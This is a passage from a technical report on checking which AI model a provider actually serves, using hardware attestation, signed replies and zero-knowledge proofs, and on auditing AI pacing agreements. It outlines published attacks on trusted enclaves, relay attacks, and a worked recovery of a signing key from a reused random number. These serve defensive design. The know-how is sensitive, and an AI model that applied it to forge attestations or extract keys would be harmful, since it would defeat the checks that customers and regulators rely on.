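- *Battering RAM* read and altered protected data on servers with Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, as Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* (2025) summarises.
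- *TEE.fail* obtained attestation keys from current Intel servers, including those with TDX, and secret keys from AMD's SEV-SNP, given physical access and control of the server's operating system.

The equipment for WireTap and TEE.fail cost less than 1,000 dollars. TEE.fail forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate". The evaluator could detect that forgery by comparing the measurements with her reference values, but not one that contained exactly the values she expected. *πCreds* (2026), a paper on credentials issued from inside TEEs, concludes that extracting the attestation key completely invalidates the guarantees.

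The manufacturers don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. An Intel spokesman told the technology site Ars Technica that more comprehensive memory protection would add significantly to the cost of ownership, and NVIDIA said that physical controls reduce the risk to its GPUs. Manufacturers may still fix an attack that is out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from December 2025 for a different attack that also needs physical access. But the survey from Ritual says that firmware updates can't repair the weakness behind TEE.fail, so it will remain for the life of the hardware.

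*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025, Ars Technica) quotes the reply of Daniel Genkin, who worked on WireTap and TEE.fail: "We don't know where the hardware is." He says a remote user can't tell a reputable facility from an attacker's basement. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier disputes the manufacturers' decision to exclude physical attacks, arguing that physical access is exactly the threat such technology is supposed to address.

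For ordinary cloud use, the manufacturers have a reasonable case. A bank that rents a protected virtual machine worries about other tenants, intruders and curious administrators. The cloud company guards the building and would lose many customers if it attacked its own servers. In a model identity check, the provider is the party under suspicion and has a motive to attack the hardware. It may also own the machine, employ the technicians and control the building.

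The price of the equipment would hardly deter a dishonest provider. At 2.50 dollars per GPU-hour, a server with eight GPUs costs 20 dollars an hour. If a cheaper model halved that cost, the provider would save 1,000 dollars in 100 hours, or about four days. The risk of exposure is probably a stronger deterrent, since several employees might have to know about the fraud and one of them could report it. A large developer has more to lose from exposure than an anonymous reseller.

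Some blockchain networks relied on attestation from machines owned by strangers. According to the same survey, every such network that published a response to the attacks either already had further admission controls or added them. Secret Network, for instance, restricted itself to a list of known machines.

### Two reports, one system

Matching nonces don't establish that the attested CPU and GPU work together. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the two devices signing with separate keys, and neither signature covers the other device. Goodin writes that NVIDIA's GPU attestation reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine. The TEE.fail researchers used this to pass attestation with a report from a GPU they did not own, while the workload ran without protection.

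In an honest system, software inside the virtual machine makes the connection, because that machine has full power to configure the GPU (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. If the evaluator has verified the software that performs this check, she has good reason to believe that it uses the GPU in the report.

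Secret Network links the CPU and GPU reports through a nonce. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* instead puts the GPU's report in the data field of the CPU's quote, presumably as a hash, since the field is small. Replacing the GPU report would then invalidate the CPU's signature. However, someone with the CPU's key could forge a quote containing any GPU report, so the combined evidence is no stronger than the CPU's evidence. Physical changes to the machine are another gap. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of generative models, explicitly excludes physically swapped GPUs from the attacks it considers.

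A borrowed report might be detected if the same GPU identity appeared in evidence from two machines at once. One customer would be unlikely to receive both reports, so detection would probably require a registry that collected them. A more direct remedy would be to have the GPU sign a statement identifying the virtual machine it shares its session keys with.

### Who has the machine, and where

Since current TEEs don't withstand a determined owner, most proposals try to show that somebody else has custody of the machine. The survey from Ritual compares what hosting companies offered in June 2026:

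| Host | Evidence that the machine is in its data centre | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nitro) | Amazon signs the attestation | No encrypted memory; everything depends on Amazon |
| Microsoft Azure | A certificate from Microsoft for the virtual security chip | Outsiders can't match Microsoft's layer to its source code |
| Google Cloud, ordinary confidential machines | None | The same firmware on a machine elsewhere gives a report that looks the same |
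| OVH, OpenMetal | None | A report from a private garage would look the same |

Intel has proposed a signed statement of ownership that would work for any host. The draft standard *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines how the statement links an identifier in the CPU's quote to a named owner. A checker compares the identifier in the quote with the one in the statement and learns, for example, that the machine belongs to a particular cloud company. If someone signed a forged report with a key from a machine at home, the report's identifier would not match any statement from that company.

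The draft leaves the checker to decide, among other things, whose signatures to trust, and the signer may not be the owner. There is no built-in way to revoke a single statement, and Intel's tool sets a default lifetime of five years. If a cloud company sold a server after one year, the company's endorsement could remain valid for four more. Bronk and colleagues therefore recommend short lifetimes and a factory reset when ownership changes, which gives the machine a new identifier. The tools are at an early stage. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced a first version that extracts the identifiers but does not yet generate the signed statements.

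Rezabek and colleagues use a second chip to establish the location. Many servers contain a *trusted platform module* (TPM), which records what the server loads and signs the record with its own key. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its data centres. On a rented server where the customer installs all the software, the check works as follows:

1. The TPM records the host software. It allows the use of a particular signing key only if that software is the expected version.
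2. The protected virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key in its CPU quote.
3. The checker requests signed reports from both sides and confirms that the key matches the hash.
4. She compares the start-up measurements that appear in both reports. A difference suggests that the reports come from different machines.

The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. Their security proof assumes that nobody can forge the CPU's signature and that the cloud company does not tamper with its own hardware. A checker worried about extracted keys would also want a list of the processors in the data centre.

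A registry project, also called Proof of Cloud, uses human witnesses to confirm that a given host controls a given machine. It plans to add the TPM check and continuous monitoring, but in June 2026 it still relied on witnesses alone, and the public could not yet search the registry. Witnesses must visit each processor separately, so the method would be slow for a large fleet.

These methods help when the provider rents its machines from a company that has no stake in the outcome. If the provider owns the data centre, an endorsement confirms that the machines are in the custody of the party being checked. A regulator could require such a provider to keep the servers used for checks at a site run by someone else, where the provider could manage the software remotely but not open the machines.

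Another option is a *tamper-evident enclosure*, a sealed case that shows whether anyone has opened it. An inspector would record the seals at installation and check them on later visits. The seals don't prevent an attack, and the evaluator would learn of a broken seal only after the next inspection, so replies since the previous visit would be in doubt. A stronger enclosure could erase the machine's keys when someone opens it, though it would have to allow for cooling and repairs.

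Researchers are also working on chips that would resist tampering by their owners. The Trustless TEE Initiative plans a signing chip based on a physical unclonable function. The chip would regenerate its key from manufacturing differences each time the key was needed, and probing would tend to destroy those differences. The signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and the full processor still needs a feasibility study.

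## Signing keys: proving possession and binding replies

An attestation report describes a machine but doesn't show that the text an evaluator receives came from it. If only that machine holds a particular signing key, it can sign each reply to connect the text to the report.

### What a key shows by itself

In a *proof of possession*, the evaluator sends a fresh nonce, the other side signs it with its private key, and the evaluator checks the signature with the public key. A toy version of a common signature scheme uses the remainders of powers of 2 after division by 23. These remainders repeat every 11 steps, so exponents wrap around at 11.

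Let the private key be 7. The public key is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. To sign a message, the holder

1. picks a random number, say 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16
2. hashes the 16, the public key and the message, and gets, say, 5
3. computes 4 + 5·7 = 39, which leaves 6

The signature is the pair (16, 6). The checker recomputes the 5 and tests whether 2⁶ and 16 · 13⁵ leave the same remainder. Both leave 18, so she accepts. The holder needed the private key, 7, to compute the 6, but the 6 does not reveal the key because the random 4 masks it. With numbers of about 256 bits, nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

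The signature shows that the other side holds the private key, or can pass the challenge on to someone who does. Like any signature, it does not tie the key to a model.

In the service described in EigenCloud's *Verify Signature*, the operator signs every reply with its own key. The signature covers a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output. A valid signature proves only that the operator put that name on the reply, although the documentation says it proves that the model is authentic. The service also joins the four pieces without separators, so the signature doesn't fix where the prompt ends. If the prompt was "Is it safe? No." and the output was "More tests are needed.", someone could later claim that the "No" came from the model.

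### Tying the key to an attested machine

The binding takes four steps:

1. When the serving program starts inside the TEE, it generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. It requests an attestation and puts a hash of the public key and the evaluator's nonce in the data field.
3. The evaluator verifies the attestation once, including the entry for the weights, and confirms that the hash matches the public key.
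4. The program signs every reply, and from then on she has to check only signatures.

*πCreds* uses the SHA-256 hash of the public key in this way. It attaches the attestation to whatever the TEE signs, so a third party can verify the result later without contacting the machine. 0G (2026), a company that runs a network of inference providers, claims in an announcement that in its commercial service each provider's key is generated inside the TEE, the CPU and GPU reports cover the public key, and every reply is signed.

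The program must generate the key itself. If the provider made the key elsewhere and loaded it, the provider would have a copy, and the attestation would look the same. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hardware signs whatever value the software supplies, without checking how the key was made or who else has it. The evaluator or an auditor therefore has to confirm from the measured code that the program generates the key and never exports it.

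### One signed record

A record for one June reply might look like this, with shortened hashes and the two-digit root from the Merkle tree example:

| Field | Value | What the evaluator tests |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reply record, version 1 | This is a reply record, not another message signed with the same key |
| Enrolled root | 89 | It equals the root in the March record |
| Settings | Hash b2…17 | It matches the enrolled system prompt and decoding rule |
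| Prompt | Hash 3f…a1 | The exact bytes she sent give the same hash |
| Reply | Hash c7…08, 412 bytes | The exact bytes she received give the same hash and length |
| Nonce | 5e…d4 | She sent it, and no earlier record contains it |
| Time | 14 June 2026, 10:32:07 UTC | It is close to her own clock and within the key's lifetime |
| Key | Hash 90…6c | It is the key in the attestation she verified, and nobody has revoked it |
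| Signature | Over all the fields above | It verifies with that public key |

The prompt hash prevents a provider from passing off another model's reply as the attested model's. A provider could have model B write the reply and then ask the attested model A to repeat it word for word, which would put a valid signature on B's text. The evaluator can detect this because the hash in the record won't match the prompt they sent. The provider could also give A the text to repeat through the system prompt, so the record has to cover that too. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a signed statement that ties together the model's hash, the inputs, the system prompt, the output and the checker's nonce. The program hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the value, so including it in every record adds almost no overhead.

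The purpose field matters because the same key may also answer challenges. If the program signed any string it received, the provider could submit a finished record for model B's reply as a nonce and get it signed. The program should therefore sign only records it has built itself.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a scheme that signs the reply's hash, its length and a marker that the reply is complete, which exposes a shortened reply. The signature also covers the context of the request, so a record from another request or connection fails the check.

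The root in the record is reliable only if the attested program computed it or read the weights from a measured volume. Otherwise it is only a label, like the model's name in EigenCloud's signature. If the service runs a quantised copy of the model, the copy's root will differ from the enrolled one. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a program in a TEE quantises the model and attests to the hashes of both versions, which would let the evaluator trace the copy back to the model she tested.

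Commercial records can contain much less. The older format described in Phala's *Signature* covers only the hashes of the request and response. A customer can replace the missing nonce by adding a random string to her request. The request also names the model, but that shows only which model she asked for.

### Relaying the challenge to another machine

Suppose a provider has one genuine machine running model A and a hundred ordinary ones running model B. An evaluator sends a nonce, which the provider's front server forwards to the genuine machine. The server returns that machine's valid attestation report to her, then sends her prompt to model B. Her checks of the nonce, the signatures and the measurements all succeed, even though model B answers the prompt.

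*Separate but Together* (Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, 2025) describes this *relay attack* as the work of an outsider who has stolen the key that identifies a service under TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. A dishonest provider doesn't have to steal the key, because it already owns it.

A partial remedy is to put a hash of the server's TLS certificate in the attestation report. When a connection opens, the server has to prove that it holds the private key for its certificate. The evaluator compares the certificate on her connection with the hash in the report. If only the genuine machine has that key, the front server can't complete the connection in its place. The front server can still forward the encrypted data, but then the genuine machine receives the prompt.

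Secret Network Foundation says that its SecretVM product does this, and that the check gives strong assurance that the connection ends inside the attested machine. According to Secret Network's documentation, the first 32 bytes of the data field hold the certificate's hash, and the other 32 hold the GPU report's nonce. This leaves no room for a nonce from the checker, so the report could be old, and the evidence that the machine still holds the key comes from the live connection.

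This binding fails if the private key leaks. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, describes the problem in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system. Cocos AI tied its attestation to a temporary TLS key but not to the connection, so anyone who extracted the key could relay the attestation. Extracting the key requires either physical access, which the provider often has, or an attack that leaks data from the processor.

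Weinhold and colleagues instead tie the attestation to the shared secret of a single connection. In the same toy arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, the evaluator picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. The machine picks 5, computes 2⁵ = 32, and sends the remainder, 9. The evaluator then computes 9³, the machine computes 8⁵, and both get a remainder of 16. The machine hashes this shared secret together with the nonce and the opening messages, and puts the result in the attestation's data field.

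If the front server takes the machine's place, it has to pick its own number. Suppose it picks 6 and sends 18. The evaluator's secret is then 18³, which leaves a remainder of 13. The genuine machine shares a different secret with the front server, so its report contains a different hash and the evaluator rejects it.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, classify existing designs by how long such a binding lasts. With the case of a bare nonce added, the relay requires the following:

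| What the attestation is tied to | What a relay needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only the checker's nonce | Any genuine machine that will answer | — |
| A long-lived certificate key | A copy of that key | RA-TLS with an ordinary web certificate |
| A key that the operator renews | A copy of the current key | Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Alibaba Cloud's confidential service |
| The current connection | The temporary secret of that connection | The design of Weinhold and colleagues; TLSLatch, by Gu and colleagues |

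Researchers still disagree about when the attestation should take place. Sardar and colleagues tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection while it opens, using ProVerif, a program that searches for flaws in protocols. None stopped relays by an attacker who had the machine's temporary key. Their draft lists 14 published advisories, though at least three describe the same flaw in Cocos AI. They recommend attesting after the connection has opened and tying the report to its keys. This looks sensible, but Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, says a formal security proof for that approach is still in progress. IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* listed active drafts for both approaches in September 2026.

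### What signed replies add

Many services decrypt traffic at a gateway, and a router decrypts it by design, so the customer's connection never reaches the machine running the model. A signed reply can pass through any number of such servers. If the front server substitutes model B's text, the reply hash no longer matches. If it forwards the evaluator's prompt and returns the genuine machine's answer, the reply did come from model A. The signature doesn't stop the front server from reading the prompt, the problem Gu and colleagues set out to solve.

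The front server could still send the same prompt to the genuine machine ten times and select which reply to forward. The attested program can prevent this by signing only one reply per nonce. If several machines run the model, they can instead derive the random seed from the nonce, as Solberg does for his proofs, so that they all give the same reply.

The provider could also sign only the replies it expects someone to check. The evaluator should therefore insist on a signature for every reply, and ordinary customers should be able to insist on one too. Since anyone can verify the signatures later, the provider can't know when it sends a reply whether someone will check it.

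The signature may come from a machine that doesn't run the model. Phala's signing machine is an attested gateway that forwards requests to other companies' servers. Phala's *Verify a Response* lists checks for customers, including that the signed receipt cites a verified session with one of those servers and that the reply came while that session was valid. Phala warns that a successful check does not imply that every provider proves the origin of its weights.

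As a simpler option, 0G's router can verify the signature for the customer and add "true" or "false" to the reply. 0G's *Verifiable Execution* says that this requires trusting the router. A customer who wants to check independently can look up the provider's public signing address on a blockchain, fetch the signature, verify it and compare the signed text with the reply. None of these steps checks the weights, so evidence about them would have to come from an attestation of the provider's machine.

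### Other things called signing

Publishers sign model files so that people who download them can detect tampering. The Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing project does this by signing a list of the files' hashes. It can use Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate for an identity such as an email account and records the signature in a public log. The signature helps with enrolment because the publisher vouches that certain files belong to a named model. But like a published hash, it doesn't show which files a server runs.

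Web standards use proof of possession to protect access tokens, which work like passwords for software. RFC 7800, from 2016, defines a field that identifies the key a token is tied to. With DPoP, a standard from 2023, the customer's software signs the method, address and time of every request, so a thief who has copied only the token can't use it. In both standards the customer's software proves possession to the service, so the customer learns nothing about the model.

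| What someone signs | Who signs | What a valid signature shows about the running model |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | The publisher | Nothing, unless an attested program shows that it loaded those files |
| Replies | A program inside a TEE | The reply came from the enrolled weights, if the program is sound and the key has not leaked |
| Requests with an access token | The customer's software | Nothing |

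The RFC 7800 field could still be useful for model identity. After verifying an attestation, an evaluator could sign a token that contains the machine's key and the enrolled root. Customers who trust her could then check replies against the key in the token without examining the attestation themselves.

### One key per machine or per model

If each machine generates its own key at start-up, an attacker who breaks into one machine can forge only that machine's replies. The drawback is the number of keys, since a fleet of 1,000 machines that restart every night produces 1,000 new keys a day, each with its own attestation.

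With one key per model, customers need only one public key. A key service releases the private key to every machine that attests to the enrolled weights, so a thief who breaks into any one machine can forge replies from all of them. A compromise is to keep the model's key in the key service and use it only to certify a short-lived key for each machine.

On shared machines like Confidential AI's, where every program has the same attestation, the data field or the certificate also has to identify the program that holds the key.

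Customers also need a reliable way to find the current keys. *AEX (2026)*, a proposal for signed replies from language model services, leaves the format for publishing these keys to future standards.

### Rotation, revocation and theft

Key *rotation* means replacing a key regularly. The machine generates a new key, attests to it and deletes the old private key. The provider or a registry must keep the old public key and its attestation so that users can still check replies signed with the old key. Rotation limits the damage from a single theft, but it helps less against a provider with equipment permanently attached to the machine, which may be able to extract each new key.

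Revoking a stolen signing key, like revoking a chip maker's key, works only after someone has noticed the theft, and the forged signatures don't reveal it. In the toy scheme, anyone who knows the signing key, 7, can produce signatures that pass the check. A provider that extracted the key could sign model B's replies and write root 89 in every record.

A thief can also backdate records, because the signer fills in the time, so revoking the key from the date of the theft doesn't invalidate these forgeries. The grant-review system in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) includes a timestamp from an outside authority in each signed record. If that authority's signature covers the record's hash, the record must have existed by the stated time, so genuine records from before the theft remain credible.

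A key can leak even if nobody breaks into the machine. Suppose the host restores the virtual machine from a saved copy, and the program picks the random number 4 again for a different message. If the new hash is 9, the second signature contains 4 + 9·7 = 67, which leaves 1. An observer sees the 16 in both signatures and knows that the random number was the same. With k for that number and x for the private key,

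k + 5x = 6

k + 9x = 1

Subtracting gives 4x = −5, which is 6 when numbers wrap around at 11, so x = 7. Ed25519, the scheme in Phala's newer receipts, avoids this by computing the number from the private key and the message. A poor source of randomness can still make the private key itself predictable. Sardar and colleagues cite a fault that made some AMD processors return insufficiently random values while reporting success, though they know of no attested service it compromised.

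### Cost compared with proofs of inference

An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes long, and a processor core can compute one in well under a millisecond. Attesting every connection takes longer. On servers with Chinese Hygon processors, Gu and colleagues measured 3.4 milliseconds to generate an attestation report and 0.24 milliseconds to verify it. Their system added 3 to 6 milliseconds to a short request. One server could handle only about 270 new connections a second, because it produced a separate report for each.

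When one report covered all the connections from the last five seconds, the rate rose to about 2,900 a second. With this batching, the client gets its confirmation a few seconds after the reply, too late to stop a secret prompt from reaching the wrong machine. An evaluator who only wants to know which model answered can wait for the confirmation and discard the reply if the check fails.

Running the GPU in confidential mode probably adds more overhead than the signatures. The 7.5% loss in the worst of NVIDIA's settings means about 8% more GPU time, which would add about 0.01 seconds to the 0.13 seconds that ordinary serving needed for 1,024 tokens in the FlashProve comparison. FlashProve needs 9.3 seconds for the same number of tokens, roughly 900 times the added time in confidential mode. The ratio is approximate because the two measurements used different models and GPUs. The customer also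 avoids a 19 MB download and 17 seconds of checking per reply, but gives up a guarantee that holds even if the provider controls all the hardware.

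## Choosing and combining the checks

A checker can decide whether she needs signed replies, attestation, proofs of inference or a combination of them by answering four questions in order.

1. Does she distrust the provider, or only an intermediary? If she trusts the provider, its ordinary signature on each reply is enough, and she can stop here.
2. Who controls the hardware? If it is a cloud company with no stake in the result, an attested machine that signs its replies gives good evidence. If it is the provider, she also needs proofs, or an independent custodian for the machines.
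3. Does she need evidence about every reply? Signatures can cover all of them. Proofs for all of them would take at least 72 times the GPU time of serving, so most services could afford proofs only for a sample.
4. How much delay and cost can she accept? She can check a signature before acting on a reply. With FlashProve, she would wait almost four minutes for the prover to finish a batch of 24 requests, then spend 17 seconds checking the proof. A coding agent that is about to run a command can't wait that long, while an evaluator who writes a monthly report can.

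Sometimes a user needs to verify one particular reply. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) gives the example of a developer who wants to show that an advanced cybersecurity model reviewed their code. Checking a sample of other replies wouldn't help, but proving this one would cost about a cent.

### A customer behind a router

A customer who buys a named model through a router usually trusts the model's developer and worries about the router. She can't easily ask the developer what happened to her request, because the router sends it under one of its own accounts, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* explains.

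In *VeriRouter*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider three ways a router can cheat: choosing an unsuitable model, rewriting the request, or altering the reply. To expose an altered reply, the provider signs the request it processed and the response it returned. Signing took 3.84 milliseconds on average. The signature also exposes a router that sells a cheap model's reply under a premium model's name.

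Many routers add formatting or hidden instructions, so the signed request may differ from the customer's even when the router is honest. *AEX* lets the customer decide how closely the two have to match. Yao and colleagues instead have the router prove in zero knowledge that it kept the customer's messages and added only text that an independent auditor has approved. The router can also prove that it chose the model according to its private index of which models suit which questions.

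The rewriting proof took 4.24 seconds on average and the selection proof 21.92 seconds. The customer waited only about 4 seconds longer per turn, presumably because the router can compute the proofs while the model generates its response. If the customer kept the same model for the whole conversation, the extra wait was 0.11 seconds per turn.

These guarantees assume that the providers are honest and don't collude with the router. If the same company runs both the router and the model, the customer has to go on to the second question.

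For an open-weight model, she can also use a method from Pal and colleagues that hides three test tokens in the prompt and compares the model's scores for them with precomputed values. Encrypted inference prevents the provider from seeing which tokens are the test. Running the same model with different batch sizes changed the scores by at most 11 on the paper's distance measure, while a single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471. The method needs a trusted party to compute the reference scores, and encrypted inference is slow.

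### A regulator with a list of approved models

A regulator who permits only approved models has to assume that a provider may cheat, and large providers often control their own hardware. The regulator could publish a list of commitments to the approved models' weights and require proofs that a random sample of replies came from those weights. ENTER.CO's news report *FlashProve* points out that the regulator would not have to see the weights or the hardware.

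A proof shows that an approved model produced a particular reply, but not that the provider runs only approved models, because it gives no information about what the provider runs on other machines. To rule out unapproved models, the regulator needs a complete list of the provider's machines and a record of what each one did.

MIRI's design for a treaty between rival states includes a way to get such a record. Simple devices on the network cables would hash all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of servers. Inspectors would later select some of the hashes at random, the operator would supply the data behind them, and computers in an isolated room would repeat the computation. The operator must be able to explain all the outgoing traffic. Even then, the operator could use an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which MIRI considers the hardest violation to detect.

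### The evaluator's case in full

The evaluator distrusts the provider, which in this example owns its servers. She wants some evidence about every reply but can wait for the strongest evidence. She therefore combines a signed enrolment record, attested serving with signed replies, and proofs for a random sample of replies.

In March:

1. The provider deposits a salted commitment to its weights and settings with a registry before it sees her test questions. It also enrols the root of the disk image that its machines will load, and an auditor confirms that both values belong to the same model.
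2. She runs her tests and demands proofs for 100 randomly chosen replies.
3. She signs a statement with both enrolled values, her results, the date and the method that tied the replies to the commitment.

In June:

4. She verifies the attestation of the serving machines, compares the disk root with the March record, and notes the machines' signing keys.
5. During the month she sends 2,000 requests from ordinary customer accounts. She checks the signature and the enrolled root on every reply as it arrives.
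6. On 30 June she draws 300 of the 2,000 replies at random and gives the provider a week to prove them.
7. She verifies the proofs against the March commitment.

She uses ordinary accounts to guard against what Anchuri and colleagues call *fairwashing*, in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and gives its users a biased one. She could also check replies to other customers by asking them for their signed records, if they are willing to disclose their prompts.

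If a fraction f of the replies came from another model and she audits k of them, she will find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. The next table shows how many audits she needs for a 95% chance at other levels of substitution, assuming each proof takes 9.3 GPU-seconds.

| Share of replies substituted | Audits needed | GPU time for the proofs |
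|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4.5 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 9 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 46 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7.7 hours |

Her 300 audits take about 47 GPU-minutes, which would cost the provider about $2 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. She downloads 5.6 GB of proofs, and checking them one at a time takes 85 minutes at 17 seconds each. A proof takes only 21 seconds to check on a single thread, so she could probably finish in about five minutes by checking 24 at once, if her computer has enough memory.

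The number of audits needed hardly depends on the total number of replies. Three hundred are enough to detect 1% substitution whether the service sends ten thousand replies a month or ten billion. But the result applies only to the pool the sample came from. If the provider cheats a single small customer, a sample of the whole service's traffic will almost certainly miss it, so the customer has to audit her own replies.

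A provider could also offer proofs for 0.1% of all its traffic. At 72 times the serving cost, this adds

0.001 × 72 = 7.2%

to its GPU time, or 9.4% at the overhead FlashProve showed under its heaviest load. For a service with a million requests a day, that means 1,000 proofs and about 2.6 GPU-hours. A thousand audits have a 95% chance of exposing a substitution rate of 0.3%.

A provider that cheats to save money would gain little at such rates. If the cheaper model costs half as much to run, substituting 1% of the replies saves half a percent of the serving cost. MIRI cites the general rule that cheating isn't worthwhile when the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a provider would gain 10,000 dollars and faces a 95% chance of detection, any penalty above about 10,500 dollars deters it. With ten audits instead of 300, the chance of detecting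 1% substitution falls below 10%, and the penalty would have to exceed 100,000 dollars.

### Conditions for the sample

The arithmetic holds only if the provider can't change a reply after learning which ones the evaluator has chosen. The evaluator meets this condition when she samples her own traffic, because she already holds the signed replies. An auditor who samples other people's traffic should first make the provider commit to the full list of replies. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang use the same order for checks on training. The auditor signs the last entry in the chain of commitments, and only then reveals the random seed that selects the checks.

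The evaluator has to count a refusal to supply a proof as a failure. If 1% of replies are substituted, a sample of 300 contains three substituted replies on average, so a provider could often avoid detection by blaming three missing proofs on lost data or crashed servers. If the evaluator tolerated up to three missing proofs, her chance of detecting the substitution would fall from 95% to about 35%, and she would need about 775 audits to bring it back to 95%.

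An honest provider's proofs can also fail for technical reasons. If one in 1,000 does, a sample of 300 will contain at least one failure 26% of the time. The verifier should therefore investigate a failure before publicly accusing the provider. The two sides should agree in advance how the provider can show that a failure was technical, for instance by letting an auditor rerun the reply on the enrolled weights.

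The service must also use the same arithmetic as the proof. In this example, the provider serves the integer version of the model to everyone, and the evaluator tested that version in March. If the provider served the floating-point version, an exact proof would fail for most honest replies. FlashProve's exact check also requires decoding without randomness, according to Infobae.

An auditor who has access to the weights can avoid the conversion to integers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce how GPUs round numbers. The auditor could then rerun the floating-point computation behind a reply and expect an identical result. This method requires a secure place to run the model instead of a proof, so the evaluator would have to trust the auditor.

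FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens leaves a gap in the June procedure. A provider that knows about the limit could substitute another model only for longer requests, which nobody can audit with FlashProve. Until provers can handle longer texts, the evaluator can check those requests only with the signatures and the attestation.

### Which failures the layers share

Each layer can catch some failures that the other misses. The table shows what happens to a checker who follows the June procedure.

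| Failure | Attested, signed replies | Proofs for a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| The enrolment record gives model B's commitment under model A's name | Pass | Pass |
| The provider changes a system prompt that nobody enrolled | Pass | Pass |
| The provider extracts the signing key and signs another model's replies | Pass | Fail, if the sample contains such a reply |
| The attested program loads an adapter that nobody measured | Pass | Fail, if the sample contains such a reply |
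| An intruder alters one reply in 100,000 after signing | Fail for that reply | Probably pass |
| The provider exploits a bug in the proof verifier to pass off another model | Fail, if the hardware and software are sound | Pass |

A wrong enrolment record defeats both layers because both compare the service with that record. The evaluator can find the error only with other evidence, such as an auditor's inspection or a fingerprint measured on the committed weights.

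A compromised chip is less serious in this arrangement. The provider can use it to forge attestations and signatures, but a proof's soundness depends on mathematics and on software running on the evaluator's own computer. To serve model B on a large scale, the provider would have to break both the hardware and the proof system.

When the checks disagree, their results can help a user locate the problem. If the signature on a reply is invalid, she should first suspect a router or an intruder. If the signature is valid but the provider can't produce a zero-knowledge proof for the reply, a stolen key or a fault in the attested software is more likely.

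### Secrecy of the weights

A check can give correct results and still leak the weights, as Anchuri and colleagues' path test does, so a developer has to assess secrecy separately.

The effect of a compromised chip depends on who owns the machine. If the developer runs the model in another company's data centre, that company could steal the weights. If the developer owns the machine, it already has the weights, so the attack harms only the evaluator, who can no longer trust the signatures.

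Sampling helps keep the weights secret because the provider makes fewer proofs. With a system like Sable, which doesn't hide the weights, 300 proofs would reveal about 1% of the encoded weights. The developer of a closed model still shouldn't accept this, since the leak would grow every month. With FlashProve, 1,000 audits a day would take about 45 years to use up the 16.5 million requests that one commitment allows.

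Auditing afterwards also lets the provider release all the proofs together at the end of the week, which hides how long each one took without making any customer wait.

### Regulation and agreements on the pace of development

When it announced FlashProve, Anthropic suggested that such proofs could help in "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). These rules would limit how fast companies develop more capable systems. Infobae adds that auditors might use the proofs to check specific commitments, such as those on how a company allocates its computing capacity.

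*AViD Workshop 2026* says companies and governments might want such tools because slowing down alone is unattractive if competitors race ahead. Each side would therefore want credible evidence that the others have also limited their high-risk work.

Proofs of inference could supply only part of that evidence, because an agreement on pace would mainly concern training. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training for models with systemic risk, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that enforcement relies on what developers report. In their design, the developer commits to the data, architecture and starting weights before training, and to intermediate results during it. Devices on the network record the traffic between machines, and the auditor demands proofs for randomly chosen training steps. This process could also show where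 a model came from, which a commitment to the model's weights can't.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working prototype would take about 36 months and add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training. They cite two more sceptical sources. Shavit wrote that zero-knowledge techniques can't efficiently handle long training computations, and Baker and colleagues reported an estimated overhead of about 500,000 times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that these judgements apply to systems that prove an entire computation in finite-field arithmetic, whereas theirs would check samples of the actual GPU arithmetic. Their reply is reasonable, but nobody has tested the complete design. The paper lists 13 open problems, and the design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which are both important in current frontier models.

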